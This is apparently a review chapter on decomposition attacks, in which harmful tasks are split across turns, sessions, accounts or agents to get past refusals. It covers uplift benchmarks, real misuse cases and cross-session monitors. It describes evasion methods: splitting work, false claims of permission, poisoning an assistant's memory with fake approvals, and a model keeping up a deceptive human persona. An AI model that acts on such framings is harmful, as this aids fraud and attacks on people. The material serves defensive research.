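Blocking at exactly the closing turn is a strict standard, and for *agents*, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser, it may be the wrong one. An agent can do harm before the whole task is complete. Pramod and colleagues therefore define a *harm window*, the part of a record in which a monitor's first flag is both justified and in time:

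W = [E, O_exec]

E is the first message in which the agent commits to doing anything harmful. O_exec is the point at which it carries out the attacker's overall goal, usually with a tool. Suppose the ticket seller has an agent that can design documents and post listings. The window opens at E, when the agent sets out to make a ticket that will pass as real, and closes at O_exec, when it posts the fake tickets for sale. A flag is too early if it comes during the first question about security features and too late if it comes after the listing goes up.

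In the benchmark's split tasks, the window is typically ten messages long, so a monitor has some room for error. Most of the monitors in this study were general-purpose models given written instructions but no training for the task. One that read the entire conversation had an AUC of 0.96 and flagged 96% of the harmful records while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones. Yet its first flag fell inside the window in only 17% of harmful records. Nearly all its other first flags came too early, often just one message before the window opened. The best monitor on this measure, which extracted suspicious passages and then judged them, reached about 50%. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same records they used for the test.

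A monitor that saw only the agent's current message reached an AUC of 0.90, so many of these tasks must contain at least one step that looks harmful on its own, such as sending an email that asks employees for their passwords. A high AUC on such tasks is weak evidence that a monitor combines information from several messages.

The window also opens only if the agent commits to a harmful act. If the ticket seller only asks for information and makes the tickets at home, that may never happen. There is still a closing turn in that case, because Shen and colleagues define it by what the user has learned.

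### From the monitor to the model

For setting A, where all the questions are in one session, these experiments suggest that a small model trained with suitable labels can separate most multi-turn attacks from harmless conversations on similar subjects, including attacks on tasks it has not seen. Model size does not seem to be the main obstacle. Shen and colleagues tried models with up to 16 billion parameters and saw no significant advantage, though they describe these trials as shallow. It is still unclear whether the monitors combine information from several questions or mostly react to a suspicious last exchange.

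None of this training changes the model that answers. GPT-5.2 would give the ticket seller the same draft with or without TurnGate, and the protection disappears if the provider switches the monitor off. With STREAM, the answering model does react to warnings, but another model has to supply them.

An assistant might learn the same skill from the same conversations, but its task is harder in two ways. TurnGate judges a finished draft, while an assistant has to decide whether to answer before writing the answer, unless it has also learned to draft a reply privately and check it. TurnGate also outputs a single token, for pass or block, so all of its loss comes from that decision, while most of the loss on a 100-token refusal comes from the wording. Even the monitor missed 74% of attacks when every turn had equal weight, and ordinary fine-tuning of an assistant on long, mostly harmless conversations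 could easily have the same problem.

A developer could address both difficulties, for instance by giving extra weight to closing turns. But the assistant and the monitor would still need the earlier questions in their input. If the ticket seller opens a new session for each question, a monitor that reads only the current session judges one fragment at a time, as Brown and colleagues' Llama Guard did.

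## How often split tasks succeed when the model sees only pieces

A model that sees one fragment at a time will probably answer most of the fragments, but the attack can still fail. The answers may be too vague to combine or contain nothing the attacker couldn't have found elsewhere. A fair test therefore has to measure how often split tasks succeed and how much of that success comes from the protected model.

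### What the protected model adds

Anyone who can download an unprotected model already has some help with harmful tasks. Brown and colleagues therefore measure *misuse uplift*, which compares the attack with what a weaker unprotected model achieves alone:

misuse uplift = attack success rate − success rate of the weak model alone

Suppose an unprotected model on the ticket seller's laptop can produce a workable plan for 80% of small frauds, and answers from a protected model raise this to 85%. The attack then succeeds 85% of the time, but the uplift is only five percentage points.

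A task shows uplift clearly only if the protected model refuses it when asked outright and the attacker's weak model cannot do it alone, which are the two conditions that Sun and colleagues set for test cases. A strong model must also be able to do the task, because otherwise a failed attack may only mean that the task was too hard.

Older test sets often fail one of these conditions. After a simple jailbreak, most of the models Brown and colleagues tested, including weak ones, scored above 80% on HarmBench's chemical, biological and cybercrime requests. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP's questions, so an attacker had almost no refusals to avoid.

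The idea of pairing a weak model with a strong one comes from *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), which observes that many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. An attacker can give the difficult part to a strong, protected model and the easy part to a weak model that refuses nothing. The ticket seller, for example, might ask the strong model about printing and have the weak one write the dishonest listing.

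In one test, the attacker wanted programs that worked but contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus refused and produced none. Llama 2 70B, an open model, succeeded on 2.0% of the 300 tasks when it did everything at once, and on 3.3% when it did the harmless and harmful parts separately. When Claude did the harmless part and Llama the harmful part, the success rate was 42.7%. Llama therefore needed the stronger model's work, because splitting the task alone barely raised its success rate.

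### Fifty questions that models refuse

Brown and colleagues built a biology benchmark to meet all three conditions. GPT-4.1's rewritten WMDP questions gave them 4,800 candidates, which they filtered in three steps:

1. They kept the 4,042 questions on which three strong models agreed about the answer.
2. Of these, they kept the 1,227 that a safety-trained Claude model refused.
3. Of these, they kept 50 that weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs.

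The paper's appendix describes 7,500 candidates instead of 4,800, but on either count only about 1% or fewer survived.

They then attacked seven models. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, split each question and used the replies to choose an answer. It could call the protected model up to twelve times per question. The table shows the share of questions each method answered correctly, with an improved version of the decomposition attack in the last column.

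| Protected model | Asked outright | Crescendo (escalation) | Best single-message jailbreak | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 20.7% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 52.7% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 65.3% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 86.0% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
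| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 84.7% | 81.2% |

An earlier version of the decomposition attack scored 45.3% against GPT-5, which is still far above the other methods.

The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates what the attacker gains. Random guessing among four options scores 25%, and GPT-5 scored 1.3% only because refusals count as wrong answers. An attacker who gets a refusal can still guess. Brown and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-7B's own score as near random guessing, so the uplift from GPT-5 is about 26 percentage points. In a control where Qwen2.5-7B split the questions and answered the pieces itself, it scored between 28% and 33%. GPT-5 added 17 to 23 points over that control.

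Fifty questions is also a small sample. If they represent a wider class of tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of up to seven points. The difference between the two versions of the attack could therefore be due to chance, but the 32-point lead over the best jailbreak against GPT-5 is too large to be due to chance.

The researchers made 15 cybersecurity questions in the same way and found a smaller uplift. They say this is partly because the models refused fewer of these questions in the first place.

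### Why cautious models show the largest gains

Splitting a question makes it harder to answer correctly. The strong model never sees the whole problem, so its answers may miss the point, and the weak model has to ask for the right things and draw the right conclusion. Brown and colleagues tested this on WMDP questions, which models answer anyway, and found that splitting the questions gave lower accuracy than asking them outright. The attack's success on refused questions therefore comes from getting useful answers out of a model that would otherwise give none, not from any general benefit of breaking a problem into parts.

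Whether splitting questions works better than asking them outright depends on how often the model refuses. As a simplified example, suppose a model would get 90% of a set of questions right if it answered them all, and that splitting the questions gets 60% right. If the model refuses a share r of the unsplit questions, asking outright succeeds 0.9 × (1 − r) of the time, so splitting works better once r is above one third. If the model refuses 98% of the unsplit questions, asking outright succeeds less than 2% of the time, while splitting still succeeds 60% of the time.

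Models also refuse some of the pieces. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the pieces but only about 1% of the whole questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0% of the pieces but only 3% of the whole questions. Many pieces must still have looked dangerous, so splitting the questions better might have succeeded more often.

Decomposition beat the best jailbreak by more than a few points only against o3 and GPT-5. Frequent refusals do not fully explain this, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused nearly as many whole questions as GPT-5, yet the best jailbreak worked on it as often as decomposition did. As developers get better at blocking jailbreaks, attackers may come to prefer decomposition even if its success rate never rises.

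The selection of questions also affects the comparison. Brown and colleagues kept questions because Claude refused them, which partly explains Claude's low scores when asked directly. The filtering did not use GPT-5, so GPT-5's near-total refusal is better evidence of how a cautious model behaves.

### Partial refusals

A model can refuse part of a question and answer the rest. For example, it might decline to explain how to copy a ticket's hologram but still list the features that door staff check. Liao and colleagues counted such replies separately when they compared eight models on 600 harmful tasks, 50 from each of 12 areas, including phishing, privacy and financial crime. An open model with 14 billion parameters, modified not to refuse, split each task into five neutral-sounding questions and later combined the answers. The researchers used this same model throughout and changed only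 the model that answered the questions.

The table shows how four of the eight models responded to the 3,000 questions.

| Answering model | Refused completely | Refused partly | Did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 19.2% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.1% | 5.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 5.4% | 8.7% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.2% | 4.1% | 94.7% |

For each task, four language models then compared the combined results from two answering models and chose the result that gave more practical help with the harmful aim. Larger models tended to win within both the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families. This fits the researchers' theorem about models that imitate their training data more closely, although the answering models also differ in ways other than size.

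GPT-5.2 fully or partly refused 21% of the questions, more than any other model, but remained competitive. DeepSeek-Chat refused fewer questions overall but did comparatively badly, which Liao and colleagues link to its complete refusals. If complete refusals were spread randomly across questions, about 91% of GPT-5.2's tasks would have no complete refusals among their five answers, compared with about 56% of DeepSeek-Chat's. A partial refusal may show that a model has noticed a risk, but it can still give the attacker information to combine with the other answers.

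However, the study doesn't isolate how much the partly refused answers contributed. GPT-5.2 answered 79% of the questions without any refusal, and those answers may have supplied most of the useful content. Researchers could check this by removing the partly refused answers and combining the rest.

The main comparison also lacks a baseline in which the 14-billion-parameter model works alone, so it can rank the answering models but cannot measure uplift as Brown and colleagues define it. This matters especially for the smallest answering models, which have about a billion parameters or fewer. The model that combined their answers probably contained more knowledge than they did and could have filled in missing steps.

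### Agents that start afresh at each step

An agent can do more of the harmful work itself because it acts as well as answers. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this in *Hidden in Plain Sight* with DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace with databases, file storage and chat. The tasks include stealing data, altering audit records and committing financial fraud. GPT-4o split each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average.

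The researchers cleared the agent's conversation history before each subtask to imitate an attacker who uses several accounts. The subtasks still shared a working environment, so the agent could find the files and database changes that earlier subtasks had left behind. If the ticket seller used such an agent, one session might produce an image and the next might post it for sale with no record of why the image existed. The attacker doesn't have to collect the answers and combine them elsewhere, because the results accumulate in the shared environment.

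An attack counted as successful only if it passed every check for the task. About three quarters of the checks used fixed rules, such as whether a database contained a particular row.

| Agent's model | Whole tasks refused | Split tasks refused | Whole tasks completed | Split tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
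| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

A split task counts as refused if the agent refused any of its subtasks. Even by this strict measure, refusals nearly disappeared for most models.

As a baseline, the researchers gave the whole tasks to a version of Llama 3.1 8B that no longer refuses, and it completed none of them. The split attack's entire success rate therefore appears to be uplift, although the researchers did not test this model on the subtasks, which are easier. Qwen3-Coder-30B, which anyone can download, completed 32.0% of the split tasks. For an attacker who already has that model, Claude Opus 5 would add about 11 percentage points and GPT-5-mini about 36.

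Splitting seems to help agents even when they are willing to do the whole task. Qwen3-Coder-30B completed about 21% of the whole tasks that it did not refuse, compared with 33% of the split ones. On multiple-choice questions, splitting lowered accuracy. This may be because an agent has many chances to go wrong in a long task, while splitting a short question removes context. Some of the increase in success on DecompBench would therefore probably occur even if the model never refused.

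GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and better safety explains only part of this. Even if every task they refused had succeeded, their scores would have been 64.8% and 57.3%, still below the smaller models' 68%. Kothamasu and colleagues read records of the failed attempts and attributed the failures to overthinking.

They also had three guard models judge each of the 1,522 subtasks on its own, and the models labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of them benign. If the remaining 40 to 50 or so each belonged to a different task, up to a fifth of the tasks would contain a subtask that didn't look harmless. Even so, most of the tasks seem to fit the definition of a decomposition attack better than the escalating conversations in many training sets do.

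### The weaker model's share of the work

The attacker's own model has to split the task and use the answers, so its ability limits what the attack can achieve. Jones and colleagues' results on flawed programs show this. In the table, "alone" is the better of the weak model's two scores without help.

| Weak model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus | Uplift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
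| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10.0% | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 |

The two smallest Llama models could do little with Claude's code. Llama 2 70B could alter the code but rarely write it on its own, so it gained the most from Claude's help. The Mistral and Mixtral models completed about a quarter of the tasks without help, so they had less room to improve.

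Brown and colleagues found a similar limit when they replaced Qwen2.5-7B with much larger open models. Qwen2.5-72B answered 68% of the biology questions on its own and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B scored 73% either way, although a Qwen3 model had helped choose the answer key, which may have raised its score. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 34% to 71%, but its unaided score was low partly because it refused questions. An attacker could remove those refusals with further training, which would shrink the gain from GPT-5's help.

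A small uplift isn't necessarily reassuring. GPT-5 added less for an attacker with Qwen2.5-72B because that attacker needed less help, but the two models together still succeeded 78% of the time, compared with about 50% for an attacker with the 7-billion-parameter model.

Attackers can realistically obtain such models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes safeguards as much easier to remove from models with downloadable weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the most advanced of these models only several months behind the leading closed ones. The uplift on any fixed task should therefore shrink as open models catch up, but there should still be uplift on new, harder tasks. Brown and colleagues point out that even an attacker with an equally good model could benefit from a provider's faster hardware or better tools.

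The problem persists with newer models. In *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, a Microsoft study of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found that permitted partial help still added up when whole tasks were refused, and that the gain depended heavily on the weaker model. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that a weaker model became better at harmful tasks after being fine-tuned on a protected model's permitted answers.

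### Invented tasks and automatic graders

These tests deliberately use unusual tasks. Brown and colleagues had 1,227 questions that strong models could answer and Claude refused, but only about 4% were also too hard for weak models. For most of the others, an attacker would have gained little from using a protected model. The benchmark shows what splitting can achieve when an attacker needs a strong model, but it gives little evidence of how often attackers need one.

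Language models also wrote most of the tasks. Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming problems for Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.1 wrote the biology questions, and GPT-4o wrote the DecompBench tasks from 101 human-made templates. Tasks that a model can state neatly may be easier for another model to split than a real criminal plan.

The multiple-choice format may make splitting easier too. In one of Brown and colleagues' published examples, the fragments are questions about three of the four answer options, taken one at a time. A real attacker usually has no list of options that includes the right answer. The answer key is also uncertain, because it is based on agreement among three models that could all make the same mistake.

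Tests with people would be more convincing than automated ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says automated tests are limited in how well they model the interactive nature of real misuse. In a human uplift trial, researchers compare people who have access to a model with people who don't. Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model can stand in for a person without expertise, but call it an imperfect substitute.

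Automatic graders are another source of error. Jones and colleagues relied on GPT-4 to decide whether the code worked and contained the flaw. Such graders can miss mistakes that would ruin a real attempt. Kaunismaa and colleagues showed this by planting mistakes in good answers to chemistry tasks. A grader that looked for technical keywords lowered the score for only 10.5% of the mistakes, while one that compared answers part by part did so for 50.9%.

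The comparison method ranked answers better, agreeing with human experts about which of two answers was more useful 88% of the time, against 75% for the keyword method. Always choosing the longer answer matched the experts' choice 72% of the time. Liao and colleagues' judges also compared pairs of answers, so the resulting ranking of models is probably more trustworthy than any conclusion about whether the combined results would work. Even the ranking is uncertain, since some pairs of judges often disagreed. DecompBench is less exposed to this problem because most of its checks directly examine what the agent changed.

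The tests may also understate the attack in other ways. Brown and colleagues used a small model to split the tasks, and the attackers in Liao and colleagues' comparison and in DecompBench fixed their questions in advance. A person who understood the subject could choose better questions, follow up on vague answers and notice wrong ones. For this reason, Jones and colleagues call their own success rates a lower bound.

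## What reports of real misuse show

In benchmarks of split tasks, researchers invent the tasks and software simulates the attacker. Companies and security researchers have investigated real people who brought harmful projects to a model in pieces. The investigators usually saw only part of what happened, and they couldn't rerun an attack against a differently trained model. But their reports show how people divide such projects in practice and what led to their detection.

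### An espionage campaign in small tasks

In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into about thirty companies and government agencies. They succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

The hackers built a program that ran many instances of Claude. It used Claude to divide each attack into technical tasks, which other instances carried out. Each task looked legitimate by itself, according to Anthropic, and the instances doing the work were not given the wider purpose. The program kept track of the attack and combined results from several sessions.

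This was not a pure decomposition attack, however. Claude also wrote detailed records of each attack's progress, so some sessions probably contained enough to reveal the plan. Some tasks, such as trying out stolen passwords, also look harmful without an innocent explanation. The hackers supplied one by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. Anthropic calls this role play the key to getting Claude to take part. Its shorter announcement of the case lists the splitting and the false claim as separate steps, but gives no evidence of how much each contributed.

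Anthropic eventually detected the attack because of its sustained activity. At the attack's peak, Claude was handling thousands of requests, often several per second. Over the next ten days, investigators traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing ways to detect such operations earlier. Anthropic does not mention retraining Claude to respond differently.

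### Four projects from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In four of them, much of the project could not be seen from a single session or request.

| Project | How the work reached Claude | How Anthropic found it | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spyware and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran | As ordinary web-development requests, through free accounts in 16 single-operator organisations | Not explained | Banned the accounts and shared its findings |
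| Guidance software for a weapons group in Yemen | Over many sessions, with separate instances for coding, research and review | Internal investigation of suspected weapons work | Banned the accounts and shared its findings |
| Buying restricted goods for Russian customers | As price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches | Not explained | Banned the account and watched for new ones |
| Dating apps with undisclosed AI personas | As thousands of separate chats, through many accounts | Not explained | Banned the accounts and told other AI companies |

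The spyware case comes closest to a comparison between whole and split requests. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when the developer broke the work up and continued in later, smaller sessions. This agrees with the benchmark results, though Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the pieces. The pieces were also different requests made at a different time, so we can't tell how much of the change came from splitting.

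The weapons group divided the work and also hid the software's purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude to help explain the failure. Banning the accounts could not undo all the help the group had received, and it had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

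In the Russian case, Anthropic describes the buyer's requests as individually mundane. But the buyer also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A model could learn to refuse to write such briefings, but the buyer would still have the supplier lists the model had already provided.

Over two weeks in April 2026, the dating apps used more than 4,700 Claude personas to talk to at least 25,000 people, who had been told that the service was fully human. Anthropic's conclusion that the deception was not visible from inside any exchange seems too strong. The operator had instructed Claude never to reveal that it was automated, and in a few sampled exchanges Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. However, no single provider had a complete record, because other companies' models produced the pictures and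 suggested replies for human workers.

### Which requests belong together

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for risky virus research. Investigating that request led Anthropic to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It argues that sophisticated users can make each interaction look beneficial, and that the warning signs become clear only when someone examines the interactions together.

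But the investigation began with a request that a filter had flagged as suspicious. Someone like the ticket seller, who asks only harmless-looking questions, may never send a request that gets flagged.

Accounts also don't reliably show who is asking. The operator of a fake-news network in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, so judging each account separately would have missed most of the activity. In another biology case, a single account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so combining its requests would have treated those customers as one person. A hacker who targeted European political groups used stolen access keys and mixed their own requests with those of the keys' rightful owners.

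Bans may not last either. The operator of the virus researchers' platform regained access within days, and the platform sent more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse.

### What the attackers' own logs contain

Providers can examine the records of their own services. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, instead studied logs from attackers' computers, which had been running programming assistants from several companies. The attackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

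In August 2026, Talos reported that attackers got past safeguards by splitting risky work across sessions and files. Its clearest example is Hephaestus, a toolkit for breaking into organisations without human supervision. Its makers divided the work among more than a dozen agents with narrow roles, so that no agent had the full objective, and they worded the instructions neutrally. Talos found a series of successful break-ins, mostly in Southeast Asia, and little or no sign that the models had objected.

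Talos treats this division of work as the toolkit's main way of evading safeguards. Dividing the work may also have been a practical way to organise a long job, since programmers often give agents narrow roles for ordinary reasons. The weapons group in Yemen, for instance, assigned roles to instances of Claude much as a manager would to a small team. A model can therefore receive a harmful project in pieces even if nobody split it up to deceive the model.

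Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, presents splitting as the central finding, but Talos itself describes claims to own the targeted equipment as one of the most common methods. Talos gives no count for either method and doesn't report whether the providers acted against the accounts in these logs.

### False claims of permission

Someone who splits a task can leave out its purpose. They can also make the whole request at once by falsely claiming permission and giving an innocent purpose. For example, the ticket seller could pretend to work for the venue and ask, in a single message, for a convincing fake ticket to test its door staff.

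In one of the logs that Talos recovered, an operator was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses, and the model warned that the plan was close to phishing. The operator then claimed that the recipients were users of the operator's old website. The model accepted this and withdrew its objection, although the names of the data sets suggested otherwise.

That model objected at first, then dropped its objection when the user made an unsupported claim. Developers could address this with training dialogues in which the assistant maintains its objection until it has better evidence than the user's word. This may not help when a user sends one fragment of a harmful request in a new session, because the fragment may contain nothing objectionable.

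Training against false claims would also disadvantage genuine security testers, who make the same claims truthfully. Some model replies in the logs included requests for written authorisation, but a model usually can't determine whether a document is real. Checks outside the conversation, such as Anthropic's verification programme for security work, are better suited to verifying these claims.

False claims can also carry over from one session to the next. A fraudster in Talos's logs wrote into an assistant's memory that all targets were approved in advance, so later sessions started from that assumption. Memory can therefore help an attacker, although it can also help a model connect fragments.

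In another log, a user who claimed to be testing the defences of a home network asked for a tool to flood servers with traffic. The model objected repeatedly as signs of an attack accumulated during the conversation, including nearly 2,000 Android televisions that the user seemed to control. By then it had already supplied the basic tool. Training on whole conversations could plausibly help here, because the model had access to the earlier turns but responded to them too late.

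Researchers could separate the effect of splitting from the effect of false claims by giving models the same tasks whole and in pieces, each with and without a false claim.

### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025, a US Army soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the vehicle exploded. Seven people had minor injuries. Police later said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. He searched for information on explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona (Associated Press, *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT*, 2025).

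Brown and colleagues use the case to introduce decomposition attacks and point out that these questions did not ask directly how to build a bomb. But police also released questions about explosives and how to detonate them, according to a Verge report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Those questions are more suspicious than one about home printing, even if a model might answer some of them individually.

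It is also unclear whether he split the task on purpose. He may have asked about each thing as it occurred to him. TechSpot reports that he asked the questions over about an hour, which suggests one sitting, but he could have used one session or several.

ChatGPT's contribution is uncertain as well. A list of questions isn't enough evidence for TechSpot's claim that ChatGPT was instrumental to the explosion's success. He might have found the same information with a search engine, known some of it from his military service, or not used the answers. Experts disagreed about how much ChatGPT's role should worry people, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025).

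As far as is known, the questions were connected to the attack only after it happened. Hoodline's *Vegas Cybertruck Blast Outside Trump Hotel Puts Heat on AI* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that an OpenAI reviewer checked whether the suspect had used ChatGPT and that the company gave his chat logs to investigators. By then there was a name and a crime to connect the questions to, which a service receiving them before the attack would not have had.

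### What the cases leave unknown

These reports show that real attackers bring harmful work to models in pieces, and that some of the pieces get past the safeguards. In several of Anthropic's cases, connecting sessions or accounts helped investigators see the whole project. Brown and colleagues call such attacks "common in practice", but estimating how common they are would require a representative sample of misuse, which these reports don't provide. Anthropic selected its cases for being notable and novel, and warns that they aren't typical. Talos could read only the logs that attackers had failed to protect.

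The reports also can't show how many cases investigators missed. The espionage campaign attracted attention through sustained activity, and someone who asks four questions and leaves wouldn't stand out that way. Known cases therefore probably overrepresent large, persistent or careless operations.

It is just as hard to tell how many innocent projects would look similar. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, even though the search focused on users the company had reason to worry about.

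The cases also don't show whether different training would have stopped the attacks. Apart from one case of copying Claude's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved the company's strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos. These models have stricter safeguards, but better training may not be the reason so little misuse was reported. Filters may have stopped attackers, attackers may have chosen models that were easier to misuse, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

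A provider could learn more by replaying the recorded requests to a model with different training, first one session at a time and then with the earlier sessions included. This would show which requests the new model refuses and how much seeing the earlier sessions changes that. It wouldn't show whether the attack would have failed, because attackers react to refusals. When a model refused to help one of the hackers in Talos's logs, the hacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work.

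## Tests of defences that look across sessions and accounts

In most of the reported cases, investigators connected the requests in an attack after the model had answered many of them. To stop an attack, a service has to connect them before it sends the answer that completes the task. When the ticket seller opens a new session to ask about home printing, the service needs a store of past requests, a way to find the few that belong with this one, and a judge to decide whether they are harmful together. Each part can fail separately. The store may no longer hold the question about security features, the search may return other people's questions about printers, or the judge may receive all four questions and still classify them as harmless.

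Researchers have tested several of these defences since 2025, with results ranging from very good to almost useless. The results vary mostly because the tests differ in how they let the defence link requests and in what their honest users ask for.

### A buffer for each account

The simplest search covers only requests from a single account. Brown and colleagues first tried a monitor that read an account's most recent requests, up to about 100. It worked well when around half of an attacker's requests were fragments. But an attacker could defeat it by asking enough harmless questions to push the fragments out of the set it read.

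They then built a buffer that keeps the 30 most suspicious requests from each account, however old they are, based on scores that their fine-tuned Llama Guard gives every request. Each time the user sends a new request, a judge reads the buffer and decides whether the account belongs to an attacker. If so, the service refuses all further requests from that account.

The researchers tested this on simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With the much smaller Llama Guard, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the stored requests contained evidence that the smaller model mostly failed to use. Attackers could still cause more false alarms with either judge by mixing in many harmless requests.

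The ticket seller would be harder to catch than these simulated attackers. A question about home printing gets a low suspicion score, so the buffer might not keep it when the history is long. The test also labelled users by whether their fragments came from questions that models refuse, so a judge could do well by noticing a repeated interest in dangerous biology, without working out which fragments complete which task. If the seller used a new account for each question, each buffer would hold only one request.

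### Clusters of similar work

Some of the same researchers later built a monitor that works without information about which accounts belong together. The system in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) converts the text of each session into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. It then adds the session to the cluster whose average embedding is nearest, or starts a new cluster. An ordinary monitor also gives each request a suspicion score.

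A language model reviews the most suspicious sessions in a cluster only if the new request looks fairly suspicious by itself or the cluster contains enough moderately suspicious requests. For about 99% of requests, the system adds almost no delay.

In the test attack, a weaker open model coordinated work on a set of hacking exercises by giving narrow subtasks to GPT-5.2 agents in separate sessions. The weaker model solved none of the exercises alone and up to 40% with this help. The researchers hid the attacks among ordinary coding and web-browsing sessions, and counted an attack as caught if the system refused at least one of the attack's requests.

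| Benign sessions per harmful session | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign sessions with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 100 | Ordinary | about 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.5% |

The researchers report that the advantage of clustering narrows as benign traffic grows. The table doesn't show this clearly, but the monitor did refuse requests in a larger share of benign sessions when set to a high catch rate. With 100 benign sessions per harmful one, it had to refuse something in 4.3% of benign sessions to catch 85% of attacks. Large services probably have a far higher proportion of benign traffic than that.

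The main result is that the clustering monitor detects attacks about 30% earlier, at 25.4 harmful steps compared with 37.2 for the ordinary monitor. But the researchers counted missed attacks as detected at the very end, and in this comparison the clustering monitor caught 85% of attacks while the ordinary one caught 68%. Some of the gain therefore comes from catching more attacks rather than catching the same attacks sooner.

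Six people with full access to the system's internal scores then spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that changing the vocabulary could spread one attack across several neighbouring clusters, so the researchers made the monitor check related clusters together. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tried variants of the same prompt from different accounts. It seems especially good at detecting repetition, which would not help much against someone who asks four different questions once each.

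### Searching by purpose

Questions about ticket security and home printing would probably fall into different clusters, because they have little in common except the seller's plan. Liao and colleagues therefore trained a retriever to find requests that serve the same purpose. The training takes pairs of fragments from the same task and moves their embeddings closer together and away from those of other tasks.

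The researchers measured Recall@10, the share of a task's other fragments that appear among the ten nearest requests in the store. On fragments that another model had reworded, training raised the small model's score from .530 to .649. A general-purpose embedding model more than 25 times as large scored .588. A small model can evidently learn to recognise purpose to some extent, and size alone is a poor substitute for that training.

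A separate judge then read the new request together with the retrieved ones. With five requests from the trained retriever, the judge Qwen3-8B recognised 74% of the fragments of harmful tasks, compared with 68% with the untrained retriever. When the researchers gave it five fragments known to belong to the same task, it recognised 77%, so it missed nearly a quarter even without retrieval errors.

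The researchers tested the retriever under heavier traffic by hiding the fragments among 50,000 real user queries. The nearest match still came from the right task 95.7% of the time. Adding five similar requests from other tasks for each fragment lowered this to 77.2%. In the hardest version of the test, the five retrievers found the right task first for only 51% to 62% of harmful fragments, compared with at least 88% of benign ones. Similar requests reduce accuracy far more than unrelated traffic does, and a popular assistant receives many of them, such as ordinary questions about tickets and printers.

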